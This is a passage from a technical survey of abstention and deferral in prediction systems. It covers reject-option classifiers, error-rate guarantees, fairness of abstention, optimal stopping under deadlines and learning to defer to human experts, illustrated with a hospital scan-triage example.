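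Bartlett and Wegkamp instead include the penalty for abstaining in the training objective. Minimising that objective directly is computationally hard, so they substitute a smoother loss with the same ideal solution. At c = 0.2, this loss rises four times as steeply for cases on the wrong side of the decision boundary as for cases narrowly on the right side. The system still abstains only where the predictor's score is close to the boundary.

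That restriction can force it to abstain on the wrong cases. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train a predictor and a separate rejector together, and show why this is needed using cases on a line. In a similar example with head scans, an aid takes one brightness reading per scan and reports a bleed if the reading exceeds θ. Readings just below θ reliably mean that there is no bleed, but very low readings come from a faulty scanner and carry no information. Because those readings are furthest from θ, a confidence score based on distance ranks them as the most certain negatives. Abstaining near θ therefore discards reliable answers while keeping the uninformative ones. A separate rejector can instead abstain whenever the reading is below a second cut-off.

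Cortes and colleagues compared their method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's on seven public datasets, with a penalty of 0.25 for each abstention. The newer method had the lower average penalty on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the "skin" dataset, it abstained on 5% of cases and got 3% of the rest wrong, while the older method abstained on 9% and got 13.5% of the rest wrong. On "liver", the one dataset where the newer method did worse, it abstained on 98% of cases. Its average penalty there was 0.248, close to the 0.25 it would have received for abstaining on every case.

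A language model may have to use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer, and training one ability can damage the other. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or delegate it. Fine-tuning on the decisions alone reduced the models' performance in mathematics to about a third of its original level on average, whereas reinforcement learning preserved it.

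### From a threshold to a guarantee

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on past cases may have done so by luck. Statistical methods account for this by testing thresholds on a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers that engineers keep apart from the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied such a method to a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They set a limit of 1% errors, to hold with 99.9% probability. The system then answered 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

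Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do the same for language models that answer questions. For each calibration question, they sample ten responses and compute semantic entropy, which is high when the responses differ in meaning. They also record whether the model's answer was right. For each candidate threshold, they count the answers whose entropy is low enough and the errors among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The system uses the highest threshold whose bound is within the target error rate.

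The entropy doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, as long as it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is useful for language models because calibrated probabilities are often impossible to obtain for open-ended text, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Data to Say No*.

One of the two bounds that Dong and Shinnou use, named after Wassily Hoeffding, is

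observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n),

where γ is the probability that the true rate exceeds the bound. If 500 answers pass the threshold and 15 of them are wrong, the observed rate is 3%. At γ = 0.05 the second term is 5.5%, so the bound is 8.5% and the threshold fails a 5% target. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the binomial distribution, gives about 4.6% for the same counts and the threshold passes.

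But the more thresholds are tested, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem keeps the overall probability of failure at δ by fixing K candidate thresholds in advance and testing each at γ = δ/K. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.0025. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the example then rises to about 5.8%, and the threshold no longer passes.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA, splitting the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of all questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of all questions wrong, no threshold met the target in any split. For Vicuna-13B, a threshold did so in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate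 in those was 5.5%, above the target.

This can happen partly because the theorem counts finding no threshold as a success, so it does not guarantee that the rate will stay within the target in the splits where the method finds one. It can also happen because the experiments tested every observed score at the full δ instead of δ/K. Dong and Shinnou justify this by saying that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold, but they acknowledge that the exact guarantee applies most cleanly to a list of thresholds fixed beforehand.

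The guarantee also assumes that calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution, and that the model and its settings stay the same. A change in the mix of patients can break it. For example, if 90% of the scans an aid answers are ordinary, with 2% errors, and 10% show patients after brain surgery, with 20% errors, the overall error rate is 3.8%, which is below 5%. If the hospital then opens a neurosurgery ward and half of the answered scans come from such patients, the rate rises to 11%, although neither the aid nor its threshold has changed. Cutting runs short at a deadline also voids the guarantee, because a shortened run is in effect a different model.

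### When abstention costs more than an error

The main objection to using Chow's rule under a deadline is that it treats c, the cost of rejection, as fixed. Bartlett and Wegkamp say that this cost should be known in advance, and mention delays of treatment as one part of it. In an emergency that part grows while the patient waits. Suppose c is 0.2 if the radiologist can look at once, and rises by 0.05 for each minute until she does. If she is seven minutes away, c is 0.55, the threshold drops to 45%, and the aid should label the doubtful scan "immediate". Beyond 11 minutes it should always give its best guess. Beyond 16 minutes c exceeds 1, and even a level that is certain to be wrong does less harm than none. This can happen in practice, since a patient wrongly labelled "urgent" instead of "immediate" still moves ahead of the patients without a level.

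Urgency does not always favour answering, because a wrong answer may also do more harm as time passes. If an error costs L and an abstention costs r, the aid should answer when

p ≥ 1 − r/L.

If a delay doubles both the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from not answering, the system should still require the same confidence before it answers. It should accept less confidence only when the harm from not answering grows by a larger factor. A driverless car that is unsure which of two clear lanes to take does little harm by choosing the wrong one, but stopping in traffic becomes more dangerous as other cars approach. A mistake about whether the lane is clear could be worse than stopping.

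The objection therefore applies to a constant c, not to the comparison of costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that varies from case to case, and a designer could include the expected wait in x. Choosing a threshold that changes while the system is still computing is an optimal stopping problem.

Estimating the harm from waiting is harder, because it is greatest for patients with a serious bleed and the aid has not yet determined whether the patient has one. The aid can average the harm over both possibilities. If waiting does 1 unit of harm to a patient who needs immediate attention and 0.2 to anyone else, the expected harm for the doubtful scan is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.2, or 0.56. This is just above the 0.55 expected from answering "immediate", so the aid should answer. A slightly lower estimate of the harm from waiting would reverse the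 decision.

This objection applies more strongly to guaranteed error rates than to Chow's rule, because they ignore the harm that abstaining can cause. A system that must keep its errors below 5% abstains on the hardest cases, however urgent they are. The hospital can meet the target while patients die waiting to be assigned a level.

### Who gets no answer

Abstentions can also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as a two-track process, in which some people receive AI-assisted decisions and others, whose cases are uncertain, receive decisions made by humans alone. In the hospital queue, the second track is also slower.

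The people who do get answers may not benefit equally either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

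Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the 50% of cases it was most confident about raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the model sorts celebrity photographs by hair colour, accuracy fell for the worst-off group. The model was often confident and wrong about that group, so abstaining when its confidence was low removed correct answers and left the errors.

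Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because models were known to do badly on some groups in them, so other systems may show smaller gaps. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on software that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the software abstained at rates between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rates varied more by school year, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

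*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a single threshold gives groups equal coverage at every setting if and only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Designers can instead set a threshold for each group, but then they must decide what to equalise. If scans of older patients are harder to read, equalising error rates gives those patients fewer answers, while equalising coverage leads to more errors among the answers they get. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) caps the error rate in every group, notes that groups with high error rates will get fewer answers, and recommends that operators monitor both error rates and coverage.

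Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust the output of an existing classifier so that it meets limits on both abstention and unfairness. Their method needs many unlabelled cases but no more labelled ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence falls disproportionately on small subgroups, while researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. Where other systems would abstain on uncertain cases in a small subgroup, its method decides them by consistency with the larger groups that contain the subgroup.

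Jones and colleagues had the most success when they changed the model itself, training it to perform well on the worst-off group. This made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. But the training requires a group label for each example, and a hospital may not have recorded the characteristic that matters, such as whether a patient already had a chest tube.

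## When should a system stop trying before the deadline?

Chow's rule compares answering with abstaining at a single moment. At each moment before the deadline, a system can answer, give up (by abstaining or handing the case to a person), or keep working and choose later. Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal stopping. The system should keep working only if choosing later is worth more, on average, than either answering or giving up now.

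### Wald's sequential test

The theory grew out of a wartime problem about when to stop collecting data. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the problem as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group, and it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. The conventional approach fixes the number of observations in advance, whereas the test Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) checks after every observation whether the evidence is already sufficient.

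Suppose the triage aid only has to decide whether a scan shows a bleed, starting from even odds. It can take repeated independent readings, each right 55% of the time. A reading in favour of a bleed multiplies the odds of a bleed by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and a reading against divides them by the same number. If the hospital tolerates 5% errors of each kind, the odds have to reach 19 to 1 for or against a bleed. Since 1.22 to the 15th power is about 20, the aid stops when readings of one kind outnumber the other by 15.

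More generally, let α be the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of missed bleeds. After each reading, the aid divides the probability of its readings so far if there is a bleed by their probability if there is none. It reports a bleed if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, reports no bleed if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise takes another reading.

In the example, the aid needs about 136 readings on average, while a test with a fixed number of readings would need about 270 for 5% errors. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low can need fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving in observations for a continuous version of the problem. When both kinds of error have the same limit, the saving is between 36% and 75%.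 It grows as the limit tightens, from 41% at 20% errors to 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%. Savings near 75% are out of practical reach, because even 74% requires an error probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

A hospital would probably tolerate fewer missed bleeds than false alarms. The saving then depends on whether the scan shows a bleed, because the aid needs much stronger evidence to rule one out than to report one. With 0.1% misses and 5% false alarms, the formulas of Doerks and colleagues give a saving of 73% for scans that show a bleed and 43% for scans that do not.

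Wald's test has no deadline. In the example with 5% errors, about 9% of scans would still be undecided after 270 readings, when the fixed test would have finished. Wald's test would continue on those scans with the same thresholds as at the start.

### Lower thresholds near the deadline

What should change if the readings must end at some point, and the system is unsure when? Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a random deadline to Wald's problem. The system knows the probability distribution of the deadline but not the actual moment. A wrong answer costs 1, each unit of time costs c, and missing the deadline costs d. The system minimises

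P(wrong answer before the deadline) + c · E[time used] + d · P(deadline missed).

With a deadline, the best policy provably still has two thresholds, but they move towards each other and eventually meet. The confidence the system should require before answering therefore never rises, and in the end falls to 50%.

To see why, we can compare an aid that is 80% confident now with one that is 80% confident a step later. If they stopped, their answers would be equally good. If they continued, both could take the same kinds of readings, but the deadline would be more likely to cut off the later one. So if stopping at 80% is the right choice now, it is also the right choice later.

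The confidence at which to stop is easy to calculate for the last steps before a fixed deadline. Suppose, as before, that each reading is right 55% of the time, and that each carries a penalty of 0.001. With one reading left, the aid can be right 55% of the time by following it, so the reading is worth taking only if the aid's confidence is below 54.9%. With two left, the threshold is 59.6%. An aid that required 95% confidence would nearly always run out of time, while one that used the last-step threshold from the beginning would answer on almost no evidence.

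Uncertainty about the deadline makes earlier answers optimal. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the deadline averaged 40 steps, and the thresholds narrowed sooner when the possible deadlines varied more widely around that average. A higher penalty for missing the deadline had a similar effect, although the shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty.

The theorem requires two conditions. One is that, as time passes, the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive soon. This holds for a fixed deadline and for many common distributions. It fails if the radiologist opens new scans either around second 20, between two other cases, or not until second 60. If a scan is still unopened at second 25, the aid has until second 60 and may have reason to become more demanding again.

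The other condition is that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing, so the penalty d must be at least 0.5. If a good fallback action lowers d to 0.2, an aid with even odds does better to let time run out than to guess. The range of confidence in which it should keep working may then widen as the deadline approaches, so a better fallback can justify waiting longer for good evidence.

### Working backwards

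Frazier and Yu's system cannot hand a case over. Adding that option makes the decision depend on the recipient's time as well as the system's own. Backward induction solves this kind of problem. It starts at the final moment, when waiting is no longer possible, and finds the best action for each possible situation. It then moves one step earlier and calculates the value of waiting, assuming the system will act in the best way afterwards. Frazier and Yu computed their thresholds this way, for 1,000 levels of confidence and 60 time steps.

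To illustrate the method, suppose there are only two moments to consider, second 20 and second 60. At second 20 the triage aid is 65% confident in a level. By second 60 its confidence is equally likely to be 95% or 35%. A right level is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Handing the scan to the radiologist is worth 0.80 at second 20, because she is free and will probably set the right level in time. At second 60 it is worth only 0.40, because she would have to rush.

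| Moment | Confidence | Value of answering | Value of handing over | Value of waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 60 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.40 | – | Answer |
| Second 60 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.40 | – | Hand over |
| Second 20 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.675 | Hand over |

The value of waiting is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.675, which is slightly more than the value of answering at once but much less than that of handing over at once. The aid should therefore stop trying and hand over at second 20, even though two-thirds of its time remains and it has a 50% chance of reaching 95%.

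Now suppose the extra work doesn't help, and an aid that did not hand over is still 65% confident at second 60. It should answer the case itself, since 0.65 is more than the 0.40 that handing over is now worth. At the same confidence earlier, it should have handed over, because doing so was worth twice as much. The worst policy here, though a common one, is to try until the last second and then pass the case on if the answer is still in doubt.

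The result depends on the radiologist's availability. If she were busy at second 20, handing over would be worth only 0.60 and waiting would be the best option. Waiting would be better than answering only because the aid could act differently later. Its average confidence at second 60 is still 65%, so it would gain nothing by waiting if it had to answer in every case.

Designers also overvalue waiting if they forget that the computation may not finish. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the aid has no result at second 60, and the hospital's preset level is then worth 0.40. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.675 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.59, which is less than answering at once. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives an example with Claude language models, in which the fast setting produces "reject" and a setting with some reasoning produces the better decision, "accept". The system carries out the better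 decision if the deadline is long, but if the deadline is short, that decision arrives too late and a fallback action replaces it.

### Giving up in the middle of an answer

A language model working through a mathematics problem may go wrong early and then generate thousands of tokens before reaching a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when to cut such an attempt short. In its setup, the model can abstain at any token, which ends the attempt. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed abstention reward r, which represents the value of whatever happens next, such as a referral to an expert or a stronger model.

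Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. The rule is to abstain as soon as V falls below r. V refers to the final answer because a model can reach the right result halfway through and later replace it with a wrong one, or correct an earlier mistake.

Davidov and colleagues prove that if the system knows V exactly, this rule's average reward is at least as high as that from either always answering or comparing V with r only once, before the first token. The rule does better than always answering if it ever abstains, because each abstention replaces an expected reward below r with r.

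A system that makes its single check later can do better than the rule, however, because an attempt that looks bad may recover. Suppose handing over were worth 0.80 at both moments in the hospital example. The rule would hand over at second 20, since 0.65 is below 0.80, and earn 0.80. A system that waited until second 60 would answer if its confidence was 95% and hand over if it was 35%, which earns 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.875. The theorem's correction for this loss is the amount by which V at the later check exceeds r, averaged over all attempts but counting only those that the rule has already ended. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.075, which is the difference between 0.875 and 0.80. The correction is zero if attempts that fall below r never rise back above it by the time of the check.

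Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is the best possible abstention rule, but under much stronger assumptions. The underlying model must already earn the highest reward any model could, and the reward must include no penalty for departing from a reference model, which developers often impose in training. Such a model always continues in the best available way, so V never changes during an attempt and waiting brings no information. The proof therefore does not show that stopping at the first sign of trouble is best for an ordinary model whose V rises and falls.

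The reward in this framework does not penalize the use of time or tokens. As long as r is constant, a system could put off abstaining until just before the end of every attempt without lowering its expected reward. The reasons to stop early come from outside the formula. For example, computing costs money, and a fallback may lose value as the deadline approaches.

The constant r is also the main difference from the hospital example. If the designer fixes r at 0.80, an aid with 65% confidence at second 60 hands over, which is worth 0.40, when answering would be worth 0.65. If the designer fixes r at 0.40, the aid keeps working at second 20, which has an expected value of only 0.675, when handing over would be worth 0.80. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting r depend on the state of the attempt, since a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate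 confidence. Under a deadline, r would also have to depend on the time and the recipient.

A further result limits how much reward the rule can add. Suppose no single token changes V by more than L. If the system abstains on a share α of questions, including a share α₁ before the first token, its gain over always answering is at most

α₁ · r + (α − α₁) · L.

With r = 0.5, L = 0.05, 10% immediate abstentions and 40% later ones, the gain is at most 0.07. When prospects worsen gradually, the rule stops just after abstaining becomes better than answering, so each late abstention adds little reward. The rule's main benefit is then the tokens it saves.

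### Estimating the chance of success

V is unknown in practice, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small neural network that takes the language model's internal activations as input. They let the model finish many attempts and label every token in each attempt with whether the final answer was right. They then train the probe on these labels to predict the probability of eventual success at each token. The probe has roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with billions in the language model, so running it at every token adds very little computation.

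They tested the dynamic rule on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The alternatives were applying a probe only once, asking the model whether it could answer the question, and fine-tuning it to signal whether it could. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 was right about 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest was 64% with the dynamic rule and 34% with the best alternative. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91% with the dynamic rule and to 75% with the best alternative. The differences were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school problems that both models already answered correctly almost nine times in ten.

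Reaching this accuracy means giving up many right answers. Out of 1,000 competition problems, Phi-3 would solve about 160 if it answered them all. With 90% abstention, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, about 96 fewer. Abstaining this often beats answering everything only if the fallback on each skipped problem is worth more than (0.16 − 0.064)/0.9, or about 0.11 of a right answer. For Qwen2.5, which gives up far more right answers, the fallback must be worth at least 0.38.

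The rule also has to let the model generate some tokens before it can recognise a bad attempt, so it saves fewer than a probe that decides before the first token. It saved 63–86% as many at 10% abstention and 92–95% as many at 90%. On the competition problems, a probe trained on the school problems worked almost as well as one trained on the competition problems themselves. In a separate test, the same approach eliminated toxic responses from Qwen2.5 at 30% abstention, whereas the best alternative needed 60%.

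In these accuracy tests, the probe only has to rank attempts correctly. The operator chooses a target abstention rate and finds the matching threshold on a sample of questions, and the resulting rate is typically within about one percentage point of the target. A system that compares V with the actual value of handing over needs calibrated estimates, but the probe's were somewhat miscalibrated in every setting. This miscalibration is a serious weakness for a deadline system, because the value of handing over changes with time while a threshold based on rank stays fixed.

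A model can also stop because further reasoning would not change its answer. *Settle* (2026) describes a way to train a model to recognise this. The method takes longer and longer portions of a recorded chain of reasoning and prompts the model for a short answer after each. An answer counts as stable if it agrees with all the later ones, and the model learns to stop reasoning once its answer is stable. This saves the time it would spend checking and restating the answer, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A system could therefore stop reasoning when its answer is stable, then use a probe to decide whether to give that answer.

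### Refusing when no majority emerges

Even when a system provides no access to a model's internal activations, an operator can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem with a fixed budget of samples. Its rule, Budget-Aware Refusal Sampling, tracks the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. It can stop early with an answer, use the whole budget and take a majority vote, or refuse because the budget seems too small to settle the question.

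The version tested on language models subtracts a margin of error from the observed gap and compares the result with 0.3. Suppose seven of the first eight samples agree and the eighth differs. The gap is 0.75 and the margin is 0.47, so the result is 0.28, just below the threshold. If the ninth sample joins the majority, the result rises to 0.36 and the rule enters its fast branch. It then keeps sampling until a set number of consecutive samples agree, and gives the most common answer overall. If the gap has not become clear by a certain point, the rule estimates whether the remaining samples could bring the error rate down to the target, and refuses to answer if they could not.

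This practical mode has no proven guarantee. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from a certified mode, which uses wider margins and limits the probability that the rule answers and names the wrong majority to at most p* + δ, where p* is the target error rate and δ is the allowance for misleading samples. With both at 5%, the limit is 10% of all questions. If the rule answers only one question in five, half of its answers could still be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

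Certification is also slow. When the most common answer has a 60% share and the next has 20%, the practical mode used about 39 samples on average in simulations, while the certified mode needs at least about 2,000 before it can enter its fast branch. Part of this delay is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove, for two possible answers, that the number of samples any reliable rule needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between their shares. Halving the gap quadruples the minimum, so a system with a short deadline cannot resolve close cases by using a better sampling rule.

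They tried the practical mode on 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a harder set, with a budget of 16 samples from Qwen2.5-7B per question. It either stopped early or refused on every question, so it never reached the final majority vote.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 16-sample vote on all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Share of questions BARS answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
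| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Refused questions the vote would have got right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

The samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the gains in accuracy may be due to chance. A system can also save computing without refusing to answer. An older early-stopping rule that always answers matched the full vote on both sets and used fewer samples on average than BARS.

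The majority vote was right on about two-thirds of the refused questions, so refusing makes sense only if the fallback is worth more than about 0.67. By that measure, refusing at second 20 in the hospital example would be sensible, since handing over is worth 0.80. At second 60, when handing over is worth 0.40, the system should give its majority answer.

BARS also measures only whether samples agree, so if a model misreads a question the same way every time, the rule stops early with a wrong answer. A probe may catch some of these mistakes if the model's activations contain signs of them, but more samples from the same model would only add to the wrong majority.

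### The approaches compared

Dynamic stopping builds on both earlier approaches because it needs a provisional answer and a threshold for giving it. It also needs a forecast of how the answer and the alternatives will change.

| Approach | What it must know | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime algorithm | Nothing about the deadline if someone else interrupts it; a performance profile and the cost of delay if it chooses when to stop | Its best result so far, at any moment | It returns a poor early result without a warning, or quality jumps only after the interruption |
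| Reject-option classifier | The cost of abstaining compared with an error, and a reliable confidence score | An answer or an abstention, once the computation is complete | It withholds right answers, or keeps a threshold that no longer fits the cost of waiting |
| Dynamic stopping | How its chance of success may develop, when the deadline is likely to fall, and what handing over will be worth until then | An answer, an abstention or a handover, at a moment it chooses | It abandons an attempt that would have recovered, or keeps trying until nobody has time to take over |

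## When should the decision go to a person, and what does waiting cost?

The hospital example assumed that handing a scan to the radiologist was worth 0.80 at second 20 and 0.40 at second 60. A real system has to estimate these values, which depend on how often she is right about similar scans and how soon she can look at them. Every scan sent to her also delays the others in her queue.

### Who is more likely to be right?

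Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every abstention. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the error of whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. Let s be 1 for a case the model passes on and 0 for a case it answers. Training then minimises

Σ [(1 − s) · loss of the model's answer + s · loss of the person's answer].

This joint loss counts errors in the final decisions, whether the system or the person makes the decision. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the joint loss reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty.

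But people are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model for detecting melanoma that is often wrong about tumours without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Conversely, a fairly confident model should still defer on illnesses the doctor knows well.

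Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every error costs the same. Let p be the model's probability for its most likely answer, and q the probability that the expert is right about a case with these features. The system should defer when

q ≥ p.

For the scan where the aid has 45% confidence in "immediate", it should defer if the radiologist classifies 80% of similar scans correctly. If a metal implant has blurred the image so badly that she classifies only 40% of such scans correctly, the aid should answer, even though its confidence is still 45%. If consulting her is as harmful as raising the error rate by k, the aid should defer only when q − k ≥ p, where q is her accuracy on similar scans and p is the aid's confidence.

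The expert may also have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history, so q can be higher than the accuracy of any model that sees only the image.

### Training the model to fit the expert

Training the most accurate model possible and afterwards estimating where the expert does better can waste the model's limited capacity on cases the expert will decide anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 scans are ordinary and 40 show patients after brain surgery, and a small model can be tuned in two ways.

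| | Right on ordinary scans | Right on post-surgery scans | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 90% | 60% | 78 |
| Model B alone | 70% | 85% | 76 |
| Radiologist alone | 95% | 70% | 85 |

A developer who judges the models on their own would choose A. But the radiologist is better than A on both kinds of scan, so the rule sends her everything and the team gets 85 right. With B, she reads the ordinary scans and the model reads the rest. The team then gets 57 + 34, or 91, right, and she has 40 fewer scans to read. Mozannar and Sontag make the same point with a classifier that can only separate two classes with a straight line. If a model were flexible enough to do well on both kinds of scan, the developer would not face this choice.

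Minimising the joint loss directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible outputs, as if it were a fifth urgency level. Training raises the score of the correct level on each example, and also that of "defer" if the expert got the example right. They prove that each level's ideal score is proportional to the probability that the level is correct, and that the ideal score for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the expert is right. For the doubtful scan and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, "immediate" would score 0.45/1.8 = 0.25 and "defer" would score 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44.

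The method requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases where the truth is known. A hospital may have few such decisions on record for one radiologist. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since their errors tend to follow common patterns, but the model then adapts to the average radiologist rather than the one it works with.

### The price of joining a queue

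A fixed consultation cost k does not reflect how many cases are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a setting where the backlog matters a great deal. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

Platforms typically let software keep posts with a low harm score, remove those with a high one, and send the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng find two faults in this. A borderline score doesn't always make a review valuable. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm an hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. Their average is exactly borderline, but keeping or removing them all loses only 0.05 units an hour per post. In another type, 90% of posts do 1 unit of good an hour and 10% do 5 units of harm. The average clearly favors keeping them, but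 keeping them all loses 0.5 units an hour per post, so a review prevents ten times as much loss.

The other fault is that the thresholds stay fixed while the numbers of posts and reviewers change. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post for review only if the loss the review could prevent, over the time people will view the post, outweighs the delay it causes other posts. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post that would go to a reviewer on a quiet morning might therefore stay with the software on a busy evening.

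Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the corresponding rule for a language model backed by human experts. For each query, the system sees the model's confidence level, for example how many of 20 sampled answers agree. It then returns the answer or puts the query in the experts' queue. Let c be the cost of returning a wrong answer and h the share of answers at that confidence level that are right. Let M be the marginal cost of deferral, which is the cost of the expert's work plus all the extra waiting that one more query is expected to cause from now on. Chow's rule then applies with an abstention penalty of M/c, which rises and falls with the backlog, so the system should defer only if

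h < 1 − M/c.

With c = 100 and a short queue that makes M = 8, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 92%. If the queue grows until M = 40, the threshold falls to 60%. At M = 100, the system should never defer.

The threshold can fall sharply as the queue grows. In the experiments, the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. Each round, one query arrives and the experts finish one with probability 0.35. The highest threshold the best policy uses in this setting is 69%. In the last round, the formula gives that threshold for an empty queue, 35% with four queries waiting and 9% with seven. With four waiting, the system would therefore return an answer that has only a 40% chance of being right. The model has no option to add a warning, which would be the obvious thing to do with such an answer.

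### Learning only from the cases people see

The accuracy h is unknown when the system starts. Nobody checks the answers the system returns without deferring, so labels come only from deferred queries. These labels also arrive late, because the experts first have to work through the queue.

Overestimates of the system's accuracy are harder to correct than underestimates. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be wrong, the system keeps deferring at that level, and further labels correct the estimate. But if those answers happen to be right, a system that relies on the observed average stops deferring and no longer receives the labels that would reveal the error.

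Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of h, which starts at zero and rises as reviews confirm the model's answers. In a run of 100,000 queries, if every review finds the answer right, the estimate is only 25% after ten reviews and 87% after 100. Lykouris and Weng handle the problem by also sending some posts to review mainly to get the label. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that learning does not use up the reviewers' capacity.

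Saketos and colleagues tested their method on two language models and three sets of questions, with a simulated queue. A less cautious variant had the lowest excess cost, meaning the cost above that of a policy that knows h, in all six combinations of model and question set. How much learning h helped depended on how informative the confidence levels were. On two sets of mathematics questions, a rule that took the agreement among samples at face value did about as well as their main method. On medical exam questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time when all its samples agreed, and the face-value rule had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best variant.

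Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to urgent cases. The experts in the model are never wrong, so the rule compares the language model with a perfect alternative. The holding cost of waiting also builds up steadily, with no deadline after which the reply is useless.

### When the reply has to arrive in time

With a firm deadline, a system needs to know the chance of a reply before time runs out. Suppose the aid sends a scan to the radiologist at second 20, which leaves 40 seconds. She takes 20 seconds per request on average. Under the usual assumptions for a simple queue, with requests at random times and exponentially distributed review times, she replies within d seconds with probability

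P = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)d),

where μ is the number of requests she can handle per second and λ the number that arrive. If she is right 95% of the time and the hospital's preset level is worth 0.40 when she is late, deferring is worth 0.95P + 0.40(1 − P).

| Average gap between requests | Average wait before she starts | Chance of a reply in 40 s | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 20 s | 63% | 0.75 |
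| 25 s | 80 s | 33% | 0.58 |

An aid with 65% confidence should defer in the first case and answer in the second, although the radiologist is far more accurate than the aid in both. These values leave out the delay to other patients, so an aid that follows them will defer somewhat too often.

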